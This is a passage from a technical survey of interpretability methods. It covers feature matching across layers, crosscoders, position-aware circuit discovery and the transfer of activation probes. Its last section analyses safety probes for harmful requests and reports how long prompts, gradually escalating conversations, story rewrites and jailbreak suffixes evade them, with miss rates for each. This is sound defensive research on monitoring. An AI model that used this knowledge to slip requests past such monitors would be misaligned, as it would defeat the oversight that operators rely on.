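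Both procedures assume that a feature roughly keeps its direction, which is often true over short distances. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas et al., 2026) cites earlier work that found features with nearly identical directions in many consecutive layers. But if a layer moves a feature from d to d′, matching by direction will record one feature ending and another beginning.

A missing match may also result from randomness in training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Many latents would therefore have no match even if two layers had identical activations.

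Closely matched features may still have different effects on the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of the image model DINOv2, recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high cosine similarity and how many pass a test of their effect on the output. It compared SAEs trained from different random seeds rather than on different layers, but the advice applies to both.

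### A warning from independently trained models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows how misleading a high cosine can be. The study used nine copies of the small language model Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random start, and a much smaller model trained on sequences of brackets. In the middle layers, at least 98% of the latents in one copy's SAE had a counterpart in another's with a cosine above 0.5. By this measure, the copies had learned almost the same features.

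When McCann applied one Pythia copy's SAE to another copy's activations, in most layers it reconstructed them less accurately than predicting the same average vector every time. McCann then used a single batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

The matching decoder directions are puzzling because the rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. In Pythia's 512 dimensions, a random rotation leaves most directions nearly perpendicular to where they started. Among 4,096 random directions, the best match for a given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.16, yet the average best match was above 0.9. If the SAEs started from the same random values and their directions barely moved during training, those directions would match regardless of what the models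 had learned.

The recovery after rotation is also weaker evidence about individual latents than it seems. In the bracket model, an SAE could explain 94–98% of the variance even in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A rotation can therefore restore good reconstruction by aligning the overall shape of the data, without aligning each feature. In Pythia, the average correlation between a latent's strengths in two copies rose after rotation from less than 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, so many latents evidently still responded to different things.

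Layers of one model are less independent than separate models. Nothing makes two models use the same coordinates, because rotating a model's entire residual stream and adjusting all the weights to match leaves its outputs unchanged (apart from details of normalization). Within a model, addition carries each vector forward from layer to layer without rotating it. But decoder similarity is only part of the evidence, so researchers who match latents between layers should also run one layer's SAE on the other layer's activations and check whether the matched latents are active on the same tokens.

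### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for several layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. It calculates each latent's strength from all the layers together, then uses that strength to rebuild every layer:

h(t, l) ≈ b(l) + f₁(t)d₁(l) + f₂(t)d₂(l) + …

A feature can have a different direction at each layer, but its strength is the same across layers. It therefore counts as the same feature if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction changes completely.

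In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents were strongest at one layer and weaker in the layers around it, often fading gradually. The latents' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even where the latent remained strong. Some latents kept a fairly steady direction, while others persisted throughout the model but changed direction quickly.

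Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP block and on the block's output. Features present in both had only weakly similar directions. The researchers suggest that MLP blocks copy many features to new directions without otherwise changing them, which would explain the drift. These results were preliminary, and the team didn't systematically check what the latents meant.

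This check matters because two features can be active on the same tokens and still represent different things. In a French passage, early layers might represent "this text is in French" and late layers "the next word should be French". One crosscoder latent could cover both, although pushing along the early and late directions might have different effects.

Demou and colleagues tested whether crosscoder latents really use several layers. They set the activations of each of eight layers to zero in turn at the crosscoder's input and measured the relative change in each latent's strength. For each latent, they then divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest. The result, which they call functional coherence, is 8 if the latent depends equally on all the layers and 1 if it depends on only one. For example, changes of 0.8 and 0.4 at two layers and 0.05 at each of the other six give 1.5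 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.9.

On average, latents in standard crosscoders depended mostly on about 2 layers. A similar calculation based on the lengths of their directions gave more than 7, which made them seem to span the network. The features may still exist in other layers, because when neighbouring layers contain the same information, a crosscoder can read it from one of them and ignore the rest.

Demou and colleagues then made two changes. They built every latent's directions from a shared set of patterns across layers, and they randomly hid layers during training so that latents couldn't rely on a single layer. The table gives results for Pythia-410M. The last column shows how well individual latents identify categories such as a text's topic or language, averaged over six tasks.

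| Method | Functional coherence | Reconstruction error | Classification score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | – | 0.03 | 65.0 |
| Standard crosscoder | about 2 | 0.05 | 47.4 |
| Shared patterns | about 2 | 0.03 | 74.3 |
| Shared patterns and hidden layers | about 4 | 0.03 | 68.1 |

With both changes, latents that depended on many layers tended to represent concepts, such as US states and cities, while those that depended on one layer often detected digits or punctuation. But the shared patterns alone gave the best classification score without raising functional coherence, so a latent apparently doesn't have to draw on many layers to be useful. Hiding layers also trains the crosscoder to do well on almost exactly what functional coherence measures, so the higher coherence score isn't independent evidence that the model's own features span more layers.

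### Dense latents from the first layers to the last

The kinds of features a model represents also change with depth. Sun and colleagues studied dense latents in Gemma 2 2B and found mostly structural signals in the early layers. Some latents tracked position in a sentence or paragraph, and some distinguished words such as nouns and verbs from words such as "the" and "in".

In the middle layers, some dense latents seemed to follow the current topic and came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. One pair separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Steering toward one latent of a pair often moved the model's continuation toward the topic that latent had marked in that text. For the 11 most responsive pairs, a language model judge couldn't tell which latent a continuation resembled in 2–5% of cases when it saw examples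 from the same text, and in 53–80% when it saw examples from other texts. This looks like contextual polysemanticity, unless the right label is something general like "the first of the two current topics".

By the last layer, many dense latents were related to the model's output. About a fifth of them promoted or suppressed next tokens that began with a particular letter. Earlier research had found latents for the first letter of the current token, so the label "starts with R" could refer to the current token in one latent and the predicted next token in another. About 40% of the last layer's dense latents read unusually strongly from directions that have little direct influence on which token comes next. Removing some of these latents changed the model's confidence in its prediction.

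Sun and colleagues also compared the subspaces that the densest latents occupy at each layer. The subspaces were similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, while those of the last few layers differed from both groups. The middle group begins about 40% of the way through the network, roughly where the late block of preference directions begins in Gemma-3-27B. The preference directions stay aligned almost to the end, but the dense subspace changes again in the last few layers. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ and an angle between subspaces can't show whether any single direction has changed its meaning.

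## What position does to circuit analysis

Most automatic methods for finding circuits include a connection either at every token or at none. But a connection may contribute to the task at one token and not at the next, so these methods can hide large differences between tokens even if every direction keeps its meaning across positions.

### How a connection gets its score

Automatic circuit discovery treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge connects each node to every later node that can receive its output. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) use a graph of GPT-2 small with 32,491 edges, none of which specifies a token position.

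To find the edges that matter for a task, researchers compare pairs of prompts. In the indirect-object task, the clean prompt, like the earlier example, names Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", so the answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt has the same structure but three unrelated names. The metric M is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". To patch an edge, researchers run the clean prompt, replace the edge's value with the one from the corrupted prompt, and record the change in M. Each edge requires a separate run.

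Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all of these changes from two forward passes and one backward pass. The score of an edge e from node u to node v is

g(e) = (z*ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

where zᵤ and z*ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the gradient ∇ᵥM is how fast M changes as the input to v changes.

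This formula contains a sum over positions that is easy to miss. A node has a separate output at every token, so for a prompt of T tokens

g(e) = g₁(e) + g₂(e) + … + g_T(e)

where g_t(e) uses only the vectors at token t. Syed and colleagues average the absolute value of g(e) over many pairs of prompts and keep the k edges with the highest averages. By the time they take the absolute value, they have already added up the tokens.

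The scores are also rough estimates. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the scores correlated only weakly with the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27). One reason is that the gradient describes small changes, and a model can respond to a large change even if it is insensitive to a small one. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, which produced more faithful circuits on many tasks. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, but both methods still sum the scores over tokens.

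### Cancellation and overestimation

Suppose an edge carries the identity of a name to a head that copies names to the end of the sentence. Corrupting the edge at "John" weakens the wrong answer and raises M by 100 (in arbitrary units). Corrupting it at "Mary" weakens the right answer and lowers M by 95. These scores add up to 5, so the edge ranks below one that scores 10 at a single token and 0 elsewhere.

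The edge carries a name in both places. Its scores have opposite signs only because M counts one name positively and the other negatively, so the signs don't show a change in meaning.

The sum can also favour edges with many small effects. In a 15-token prompt, an edge that scores 8 at every token totals 120 and outranks an edge that scores 100 at one token and 0 elsewhere.

In both examples, the sum correctly estimates the effect of patching the edge at all tokens at once. The mistake is to use it to judge whether the edge matters at any individual token.

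*AtP* (2024) had already listed cancellation among the failures of attribution patching. Haklay and colleagues measured how much it occurs between tokens of the same prompt, using the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They first ranked edges by summing absolute scores over all tokens and prompts, which prevents cancellation. They then ranked them again by summing signed scores within each prompt before taking absolute values. To measure overestimation, they compared the absolute-sum ranking with one that used only each edge's largest absolute score in a prompt. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data. The table shows the percentage of top edges that changed.

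| Edges kept | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1 | 3.9 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| Top 5% | 13.4 | 2.4 | 14.6 | 2.1 |
| Top 10% | 12.1 | 2.3 | 12.4 | 2.2 |

If the graph has 32,491 edges, the top 1% contains about 325, and cancellation changes about 56 of them. These differences are substantial, but they don't show which ranking is better. An edge that does a little at every token may be more important than its largest score suggests. Researchers have to build circuits from the rankings and test them to find out which is better.

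### Positions in the indirect-object circuit

"Interpretability in the Wild" (2023) specifies positions for the indirect-object circuit, which was found by hand. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it reports that some heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before. Other heads pass this information to the last token, where it makes "name mover" heads attend less to "John", so they copy "Mary" instead. The circuit uses five positions: "Mary", the first "John", the token after it, the second "John" and the last token.

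They tested the circuit by replacing everything outside it with average activations, including the circuit's own heads at any token where the circuit doesn't use them. The circuit retained 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied this procedure in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and got consistently lower scores when they ablated at every token position instead of following the positions in the circuit.

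A lower score isn't necessarily worse here, because a score above 100% means the circuit alone prefers the right answer, "Mary", more strongly than the whole model does. The median score was well over 100% when Miller and colleagues kept only the circuit's specific edges at its specific positions, which is the test closest to the original hypothesis. The circuit therefore probably lacked something that works against the right answer. Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("John and Mary") than when it came second. If a circuit specifies token positions, Miller and colleagues recommend testing it at those positions.

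Another of their examples shows that patching can miss position information. They studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a program instead of trained, that computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". The model uses one edge only for each token's position. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so patching this edge changes nothing, and discovery methods based on patching will leave it out. Replacing its activation with zeros destroys the information and shows that the model needs it. Patching would also miss any edge in a language model that conveys only position, as long as the two prompts line up token by token.

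### Scoring each position separately

Haklay and colleagues' position-aware edge attribution patching keeps a separate score g_t(e) for each edge e at each token position t, so an edge can belong to the circuit at token 12 but not at token 4. The method also adds edges between tokens. In the ordinary graph, an edge connects two components at the same token, so the graph doesn't show how information moves between tokens inside the attention heads.

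A head at token t depends on an earlier token t′ through the value it copies from t′ and through its attention weight on t′, which it computes by comparing its query at t with the key at t′. The method replaces the value, key, or query with its corrupted version, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient of M at that output. Suppose a head at the last token gives "Mary" a weight of 0.7. Replacing the value at "Mary" changes what the head copies but leaves the weight at 0.7. Replacing the key might lower the weight to 0.3, so the head copies more from other tokens. The scores can therefore distinguish a token that supplies information from one that affects the head's attention weights.

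The first test used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", after which GPT-2 small should predict a number above 41. All the prompts had the same number of tokens, and each position had the same role in every prompt. The position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful.

Some of that saving comes from how edges are counted. An ordinary circuit that needs an edge at one token has to keep it at every token, which means 12 copies in a 12-token prompt. The extra copies also let through information that the task may not need, so removing them makes the circuit a more specific claim about what the model uses.

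### Schemas for inputs of different lengths

Most texts don't line up token by token. If one prompt is about a "war" and another about the "Black Plague", every later token is at a different position, so averaging the scores for token 7 would mix unrelated words. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema that divides each prompt into labelled spans. "War" and "Black Plague" could each be the "subject" span in their prompts.

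The method scores the edges between individual tokens, then adds up the scores for edges that connect the same pair of spans. It averages these totals over the prompts and chooses a circuit in a simplified graph with one position per span. To test the circuit on a prompt, it converts each edge between spans back into edges between all the tokens in those spans.

A schema that groups tokens into spans still sums an edge's scores within each span. If an edge scores +100 at one token and −95 at another in the same span, the total is 5, so the schema needs to put tokens with different roles in separate spans.

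Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the schemas and apply them to the prompts. In one version, Claude also received a mask showing the tokens to which the studied model's output was most sensitive. For the years task, both the human schema and the one written with the mask separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits in one span. Circuits from that schema were less faithful at small sizes but more faithful at larger ones.

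The main measure of faithfulness was how often the circuit predicted the same final token as the full model. The tests covered the years task in GPT-2 small, the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and a gender-bias task in Llama-3-8B. In the bias task, the model must say whom "she" refers to in sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them". The researchers kept only the examples the model got wrong because of a stereotype.

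In all four cases, position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than ordinary ones. Circuits based on Claude's schemas with the mask were about as faithful as those based on human schemas, and slightly more faithful on the indirect-object task in Llama. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the human schema, worked out for GPT-2, may suit Llama less well.

These results are good evidence that circuits should specify where each connection matters. They are weaker evidence that token position itself matters, because a span is defined by its role in the sentence, like "the second name", and can start at different token positions in different prompts. The schemas also require the same spans in the same order in every prompt, so the experiments can't separate a span's role from its place in that order.

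A positional circuit doesn't show that a component works differently at different tokens. The name mover heads matter at the last token because that is where the model makes its prediction. They may copy names in the same way at other tokens without affecting the metric M.

Two circuits with different edges may compute the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares 75 circuits from five Pythia models, found by varying how common the words were in a copying task. The circuits differed, but edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most circuits were enough for at least 99% of circuit performance. Someone who finds different edges at two positions should therefore test each set at the other position before concluding that the model uses two mechanisms.

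Newer circuit studies still often ignore token positions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a circuit for each prompt and keeps the components that appear in a chosen share of those circuits. It counts 234 possible components in Gemma 2 2B, one for each attention head and MLP block, so it doesn't count the same head or block separately at different positions.

### Othello-GPT's end game

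The board circuit in Othello-GPT is a good test of whether one explanation holds throughout an input. Editing the directions for "mine" and "yours" changes the model's moves, which suggests that the model computes the board state and then uses it to find legal moves. If that is the whole explanation, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves.

For every move number, Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer at which linear probes got all 64 squares right and the first layer at which the model's top N predictions were exactly the N legal moves. From about move 30, halfway through the game, the model sometimes predicted the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one at which the probes recovered the full board. This became more common as the game went on.

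Requiring the whole board might be too strict, since a legal move depends on only a few squares. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 90% of the board, and with only the squares that make the legal moves possible. They still found that, late in the game, moves appeared before boards.

The model may have simpler rules for the end game. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, and the model represents which squares are empty early in the network. After the first layer's attention heads, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time.

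The test for legal moves also becomes easier to pass by luck as the board fills. If 5 of 6 empty squares are legal, a model that represents only which squares are empty has a 1 in 6 chance of picking the right five. With 10 legal moves among 30 empty squares, its chance is about 1 in 30 million. Some of the early-layer successes may therefore come from a rough prediction that later layers refine, rather than from a complete second circuit.

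The board directions still work late in the game. Nanda and colleagues edited a disc's owner in 1,000 positions after move 30, which reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. That 94% reduction is almost as large as the 96% in their main experiment. So the original claim about the board circuit was incomplete but not false. The model uses the board throughout the game, and probably has another way to find moves in the second half.

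The claim that the board comes first could reasonably be limited to moves up to about 30, but move number may not be the cause. Every move fills one square, so the move number determines how many squares are empty, while the share of those squares that are legal to play varies between games. Comparing games at the same move number would show whether the shortcut depends on that share.

### One position or several

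Patching a single token can also lead to the wrong conclusion. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, studied how Llama-3.2-3B learns a task, such as turning "cat" into "CAT", from five examples in the prompt. At the layers reported, a probe on the last token of the examples identified with 100% accuracy which of eight tasks the prompt demonstrated. This accuracy is less impressive because that token belongs to an answer, and answers such as "CAT", "10" and "positive" already suggest different tasks.

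Cheng and Zhang then replaced the activation at that token with its average from prompts for another task. The model never switched to the other task, whichever of its 28 layers they used. Replacing the activation at the first token of the final question had the same result. Setting the activation at the last example token to zero in a middle layer didn't reduce accuracy, so that activation evidently wasn't necessary.

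Replacing the activations at all the example tokens in layer 8 worked much better. When the prompt asked the model to repeat a word and the new activations came from prompts about capitalizing, the model capitalized the word in 96% of cases. Replacing activations only at the examples' answer tokens gave 94%, while replacing them only at the input tokens gave 0%.

The 96% figure comes from a favourable pair of tasks, while the average over 56 pairs was 16.7% and only seven pairs reached 50%. Format mattered more than the task. For example, nothing transferred between capitalizing a word and capitalizing it and adding a full stop. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the example tokens jointly encode a template for the output.

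This task doesn't causally depend on the last example token, even though a probe can read the task there. A causal claim has to cover a set of positions instead of one. The experiment doesn't rule out all individual positions, since it tested only two, and neither was the final token of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. Within the examples, the exact position seems to matter only partly. When Cheng and Zhang shuffled the new activations among the positions, 55% of cases for this pair still transferred, compared with 95% without shuffling.

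Redundancy of this kind is a problem for position-aware circuit discovery. If a model follows whichever task most of the five examples show, changing one example still leaves a majority of four to one. Patching an edge that carries the task would therefore have no effect at any single token. Its score at every position would be zero, and so would the sum. Patching the edge at all tokens at once would reveal its importance. Position-aware scoring can correct for cancellation, but researchers also need to test groups of positions together.

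In Noël's study of where to measure a latent's effect, the choice of token changed how important a latent seemed, but here no single example token would have worked.

### Retrieval by order or by content

A circuit claim can also fail to carry over to a model that encodes position differently. Earlier research on how language models retrieve facts from a prompt covered only models that use RoPE in every layer. *Shifting Mechanisms* compares 13 such models with 9 newer ones that vary the encoding between layers.

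The prompts listed objects and the boxes that held them, then asked which box held a particular object. The experimenters copied an activation from a source prompt into a target prompt with different pairings. In their illustration, the answer to the source prompt is box A, which is first in its list and contains a hat. In the target prompt, box B is first and the hat is in box C. A model that retrieves by order will output B, and one that retrieves by the object's name will output C. If the activation points directly to the answer, the model will output A. The paper classes retrieval by name and by direct pointer as retrieval by content.

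Pooled over 29 tasks, the ratio of retrieval by order to retrieval by content was at least 0.59 in every model with RoPE throughout and at most 0.53 in every hybrid. Order therefore accounted for at least 37% of the classified answers in the first group and at most 35% in the second, so the closest models in the two groups differed little. Across all models, the share ranged from 22% in Gemma 4 2B to 65% in Qwen2.5 72B.

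Stronger evidence comes from three 665-million-parameter models that had the same training setup and differed only in their attention and position encoding. "Local" layers attend only to the nearest 128 tokens, and "global" layers attend to the whole text. The first two columns give the percentage of answers, and the last two give the accuracy of linear probes for an item's place in the list and for the object paired with it.

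| Model | By order | By content | Place probe | Object probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All global, RoPE in every layer | 17.6 | 58.2 | 94.8 | 99.0 |
| Local and global, RoPE in every layer | 19.4 | 48.7 | 91.6 | 98.8 |
| Local and global, RoPE only in local layers | 10.0 | 70.0 | 82.7 | 99.4 |

Removing RoPE from the global layers roughly halved retrieval by order and made an item's place harder to read, but left the object easy to read. The paper suggests that local layers attend to too little of the list to number its items reliably. All three models relied mainly on content in this task, so position encoding changed the balance between retrieval by order and retrieval by content without replacing one with the other.

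The balance seems to affect which tasks the models do well. When a prompt asked for several values stored under the same key, the model without RoPE in its global layers scored 80.8%, compared with 35.0% for the model with RoPE throughout. It was worse at telling similar keys apart, scoring 57.4% compared with the other model's 84.6% when the keys shared two of their four words.

The earlier accounts of retrieval by order were therefore incomplete. They need to include the kind of model and how often it uses each mechanism. Adding a token position wouldn't fix them, because "order" here already means an item's place in the list.

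### Features that span two tokens

Anthropic's *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) reports preliminary results from multi-token transcoders, whose features describe both what information moves between tokens and where it moves. These transcoders imitate an attention layer, or a whole layer including its MLP block. An encoder computes feature strengths at each source token, much as a sparse autoencoder does. A weighted combination of the layer's attention patterns, specific to each feature, then carries that feature's strength to other tokens, where a decoder converts the arriving strengths into the layer's output.

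The team trained versions with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns, including one that attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests that attention features are often spread over several heads. If so, a circuit made of whole heads may be too coarse, even if it specifies positions.

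One feature tracked negative sentiment that was about to be negated. Its output was positive until the negation and negative afterwards. The feature's direction stayed the same and only the sign of its strength changed, but a researcher who looked only at its effect on the output might conclude that the direction had changed meaning halfway through the sentence.

Jermyn and colleagues asked readers to treat the results like early experiments shared at a lab meeting. The method covers one layer at a time and takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can show where information moves but not why the model attends there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these explanations to graphs of how a model produces its output. Each feature in a multi-token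 transcoder has one encoder direction and one decoder direction for all token positions, so the method describes how information moves between positions but assumes that each direction means the same thing at every position.

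## What position does to probe transfer

A probe that screens requests to a chat model may be trained on prompts of a few hundred tokens and later used on prompts of a million. If it misses an attack in a long prompt, its direction may represent something else there. Simpler explanations are that all the readings have shifted relative to the probe's threshold, or that the rule for combining token readings into one score doesn't suit long texts.

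### Three kinds of failure

A probe with direction w gives the reading s_t = w · h_t at token t, where h_t is the activation. It pools the readings s₁, …, s_T into one score for the text and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. The direction, the pooling and the threshold can each fail while the other two still work.

AUROC helps tell these failures apart because it depends only on how a probe ranks examples, not on the threshold. A researcher can compute it for the pooled score and for single tokens, such as the words of a harmful request and comparable words in harmless texts.

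| What failed | AUROC at single tokens | AUROC of the pooled score | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | high | high | a new threshold |
| Pooling | high | low | a new pooling rule |
| Direction | low | low | a new direction, if one exists |

If a probe's direction fails at some positions, the next step is to train a new probe there. If the new probe works, the model still represents the property at those positions, but along a different direction. If it also fails, the property may not be linearly decodable there.

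The AUROC has to be computed separately at each position, because pooling positions can make a direction seem less reliable when only an offset has changed. Suppose readings at position 20 are 1 for true statements and 3 for false ones, while at position 400 they are 4 and 6. The ranking is perfect at both positions. But if a researcher pools equal numbers of all four groups, true statements at position 400 outrank false ones at position 20, and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

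### Moving the threshold

*Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) describes a failure that came mostly from the probes' thresholds. The probes predict whether a text contains enough information to answer a question. The test texts had a short background, sometimes followed by useful evidence or an irrelevant sentence. The probes could rank examples well even when their thresholds didn't suit new scenarios. Choosing a new threshold on half of the scenarios, with the weights frozen, raised balanced accuracy (the mean of the two classes' accuracies) to about 0.9 on the other half.

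Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, reach a similar conclusion about a probe for violations of written rules and safety policies, but their evidence is weaker. They fitted one direction to ten collections of text and tested it on an eleventh, repeating this with each collection as the test. The average AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 when the direction was fitted to the same collection it was tested on. With the threshold fixed at the setting meant to catch 95% of violations, the false-alarm rate rose to 77–94%. They conclude that the direction transfers to new collections but the threshold doesn't.

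However, an AUROC of 0.728 implies many false alarms. If the readings in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, any threshold that catches 95% of cases would also flag about 78% or more of the harmless ones. Much of the problem may therefore lie in the probe's direction. When Sadhu and colleagues withheld all the safety collections or all the compliance collections from training, the AUROC on the withheld group fell to about chance (0.55 and 0.48), and changing the threshold can't fix that.

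*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) shows both problems. Five probes for harmful requests had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on broad test data but only 0.701–0.860 on 70 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Even with thresholds chosen on matched pairs, error rates were 23–33%. But the probes ranked the harmful request above its harmless match in 83–93% of pairs. This suggests that each pair's topic shifts the probe readings for both requests, much as position did in the invented example, so no single threshold works for every pair.

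### How pooling depends on length

There are three common ways to pool readings:

mean: (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) ÷ T

attention: a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_T s_T, where a_t = exp(q · h_t) ÷ [exp(q · h₁) + … + exp(q · h_T)]

maximum: the largest of s₁, …, s_T

In attention pooling, q is a second learned vector that sets each token's weight. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses attention and maximum versions that first pass each activation through a small MLP and then add up the results of several such heads.

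Suppose a probe outputs 10 at each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request and 0 at every other token. Its mean output is 1 over a 500-token prompt but about 0.0006 over a 900,000-token prompt, even though the probe's outputs on the request are the same.

Attention pooling delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it. If q · h_t is 5 higher for the harmful tokens than for the rest, each harmful token gets about 148 times as much weight as a harmless one. The harmful tokens together then receive 94% of the weight in the short prompt but 0.8% in the long one.

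The maximum stays at 10 in both prompts, but maximum pooling produces false alarms instead, because every additional token is another chance for a high reading. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, it would flag about 1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and nearly all of those with 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues combine the two approaches in a rolling attention probe, which applies attention pooling within each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest window score. Within a window, a harmful token shares attention weight with only nine others, however long the prompt is, and a single outlier token score affects the result less than it does under simple maximum pooling.

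### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, and set the thresholds using short prompts. Their tests included very long prompts, made by adding code repositories to a request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

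The table gives error rates in percent. "Harmless conversations" here are ones about cybersecurity that resemble attacks.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Linear, maximum of a running average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
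| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Trained with attention, used with maximum | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 2.7 | 70.5 |
| Rolling attention | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.7 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 32.1 | 6.6 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |

AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, produced a probe that uses a form of maximum pooling. The probe's overall test error was 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts. That attention probe cost 22 times as much to train as a probe trained on short prompts. Both error figures are weighted averages in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, so a probe with an error of 2.53% could still miss a third of multi-turn attacks.

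The results suggest that much of the failure on long prompts came from the pooling, and that the readings at individual tokens largely carried over. This is an inference, because Kramár and colleagues don't report how well single tokens separate attacks from harmless text in long prompts. The best evidence is in the second and fourth rows of the table, where probes trained with mean or attention pooling were used with a different pooling and nothing else changed. For a detector that flags prompts at random, the miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to 100%. On long prompts, the new pooling cut this total from 99.6% to 15.3% for the linear probe and from 87.9% to 44.0% for the attention probe. The readings must still have contained a lot of information about which prompts were attacks.

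We can't tell from the first row alone whether pooling or the threshold caused the failure. If the mean scores of long attacks were still slightly above those of long harmless prompts, a much lower threshold might have worked. In either case, the single-token readings would have been unaffected.

Some of the long attacks were also easier to detect than their length suggests. The harmful request could come at the start of the prompt, at the end or just before the last repository. In a model with a causal mask, a request at the start produces the same readings as it would in a short prompt, so detecting it isn't evidence that a probe works at late positions. But rolling attention missed only 3.0% of the attacks overall, and a probe that worked only at the start would have missed most of those with the request placed later.

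Multi-turn conversations give a different result. Replacing the mean with the maximum of a running average reduced the linear probe's missed attacks from 63.3% to 5.4%, but raised its false alarms from 8.2% to 75.4%. The total went up, from 71.5% to 80.8%. The attention, rolling attention and AlphaEvolve probes all had totals of 38–39%. Pooling therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem here. In these conversations, harmless-looking questions gradually become malicious, so no single message may look like an attack. (The harmless conversations were also deliberately difficult, unlike the ordinary coding requests in the long prompts, so the totals for the two tests aren't directly comparable.)

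Pooling mattered more for attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The rolling attention probe in the table missed 42.5% of them, about as many as ordinary attention (43.4%), but a version with maximum pooling missed only 23.0%. Its false positive rate did not rise on ordinary short prompts, but it rose from 6.7% to 12.8% on short harmless cybersecurity requests. Taking the maximum of a running average also reduced the linear probe's misses on these stories from 47.6% to 14.2%. Existing jailbreaks, which make fixed changes such as adding a suffix, were a problem mainly for the linear probe with mean pooling, which missed 70.5% of them, compared with 2.4% for the attention probe. Part of that gap may arise because the added text dilutes the mean, but the attention probe also has an MLP, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

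### Which token to read

Many probes avoid pooling by reading only the last token. This works if the model has collected the relevant information there, which depends on the property being probed and on how the text ends.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained on synthetic conversations and tested on six other collections. Last-token probes did consistently poorly, while attention and mean pooling were among the best methods. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Probes that used a maximum came close to the best methods only on a collection of medical dialogues, where a few words may have been enough to identify the stakes.

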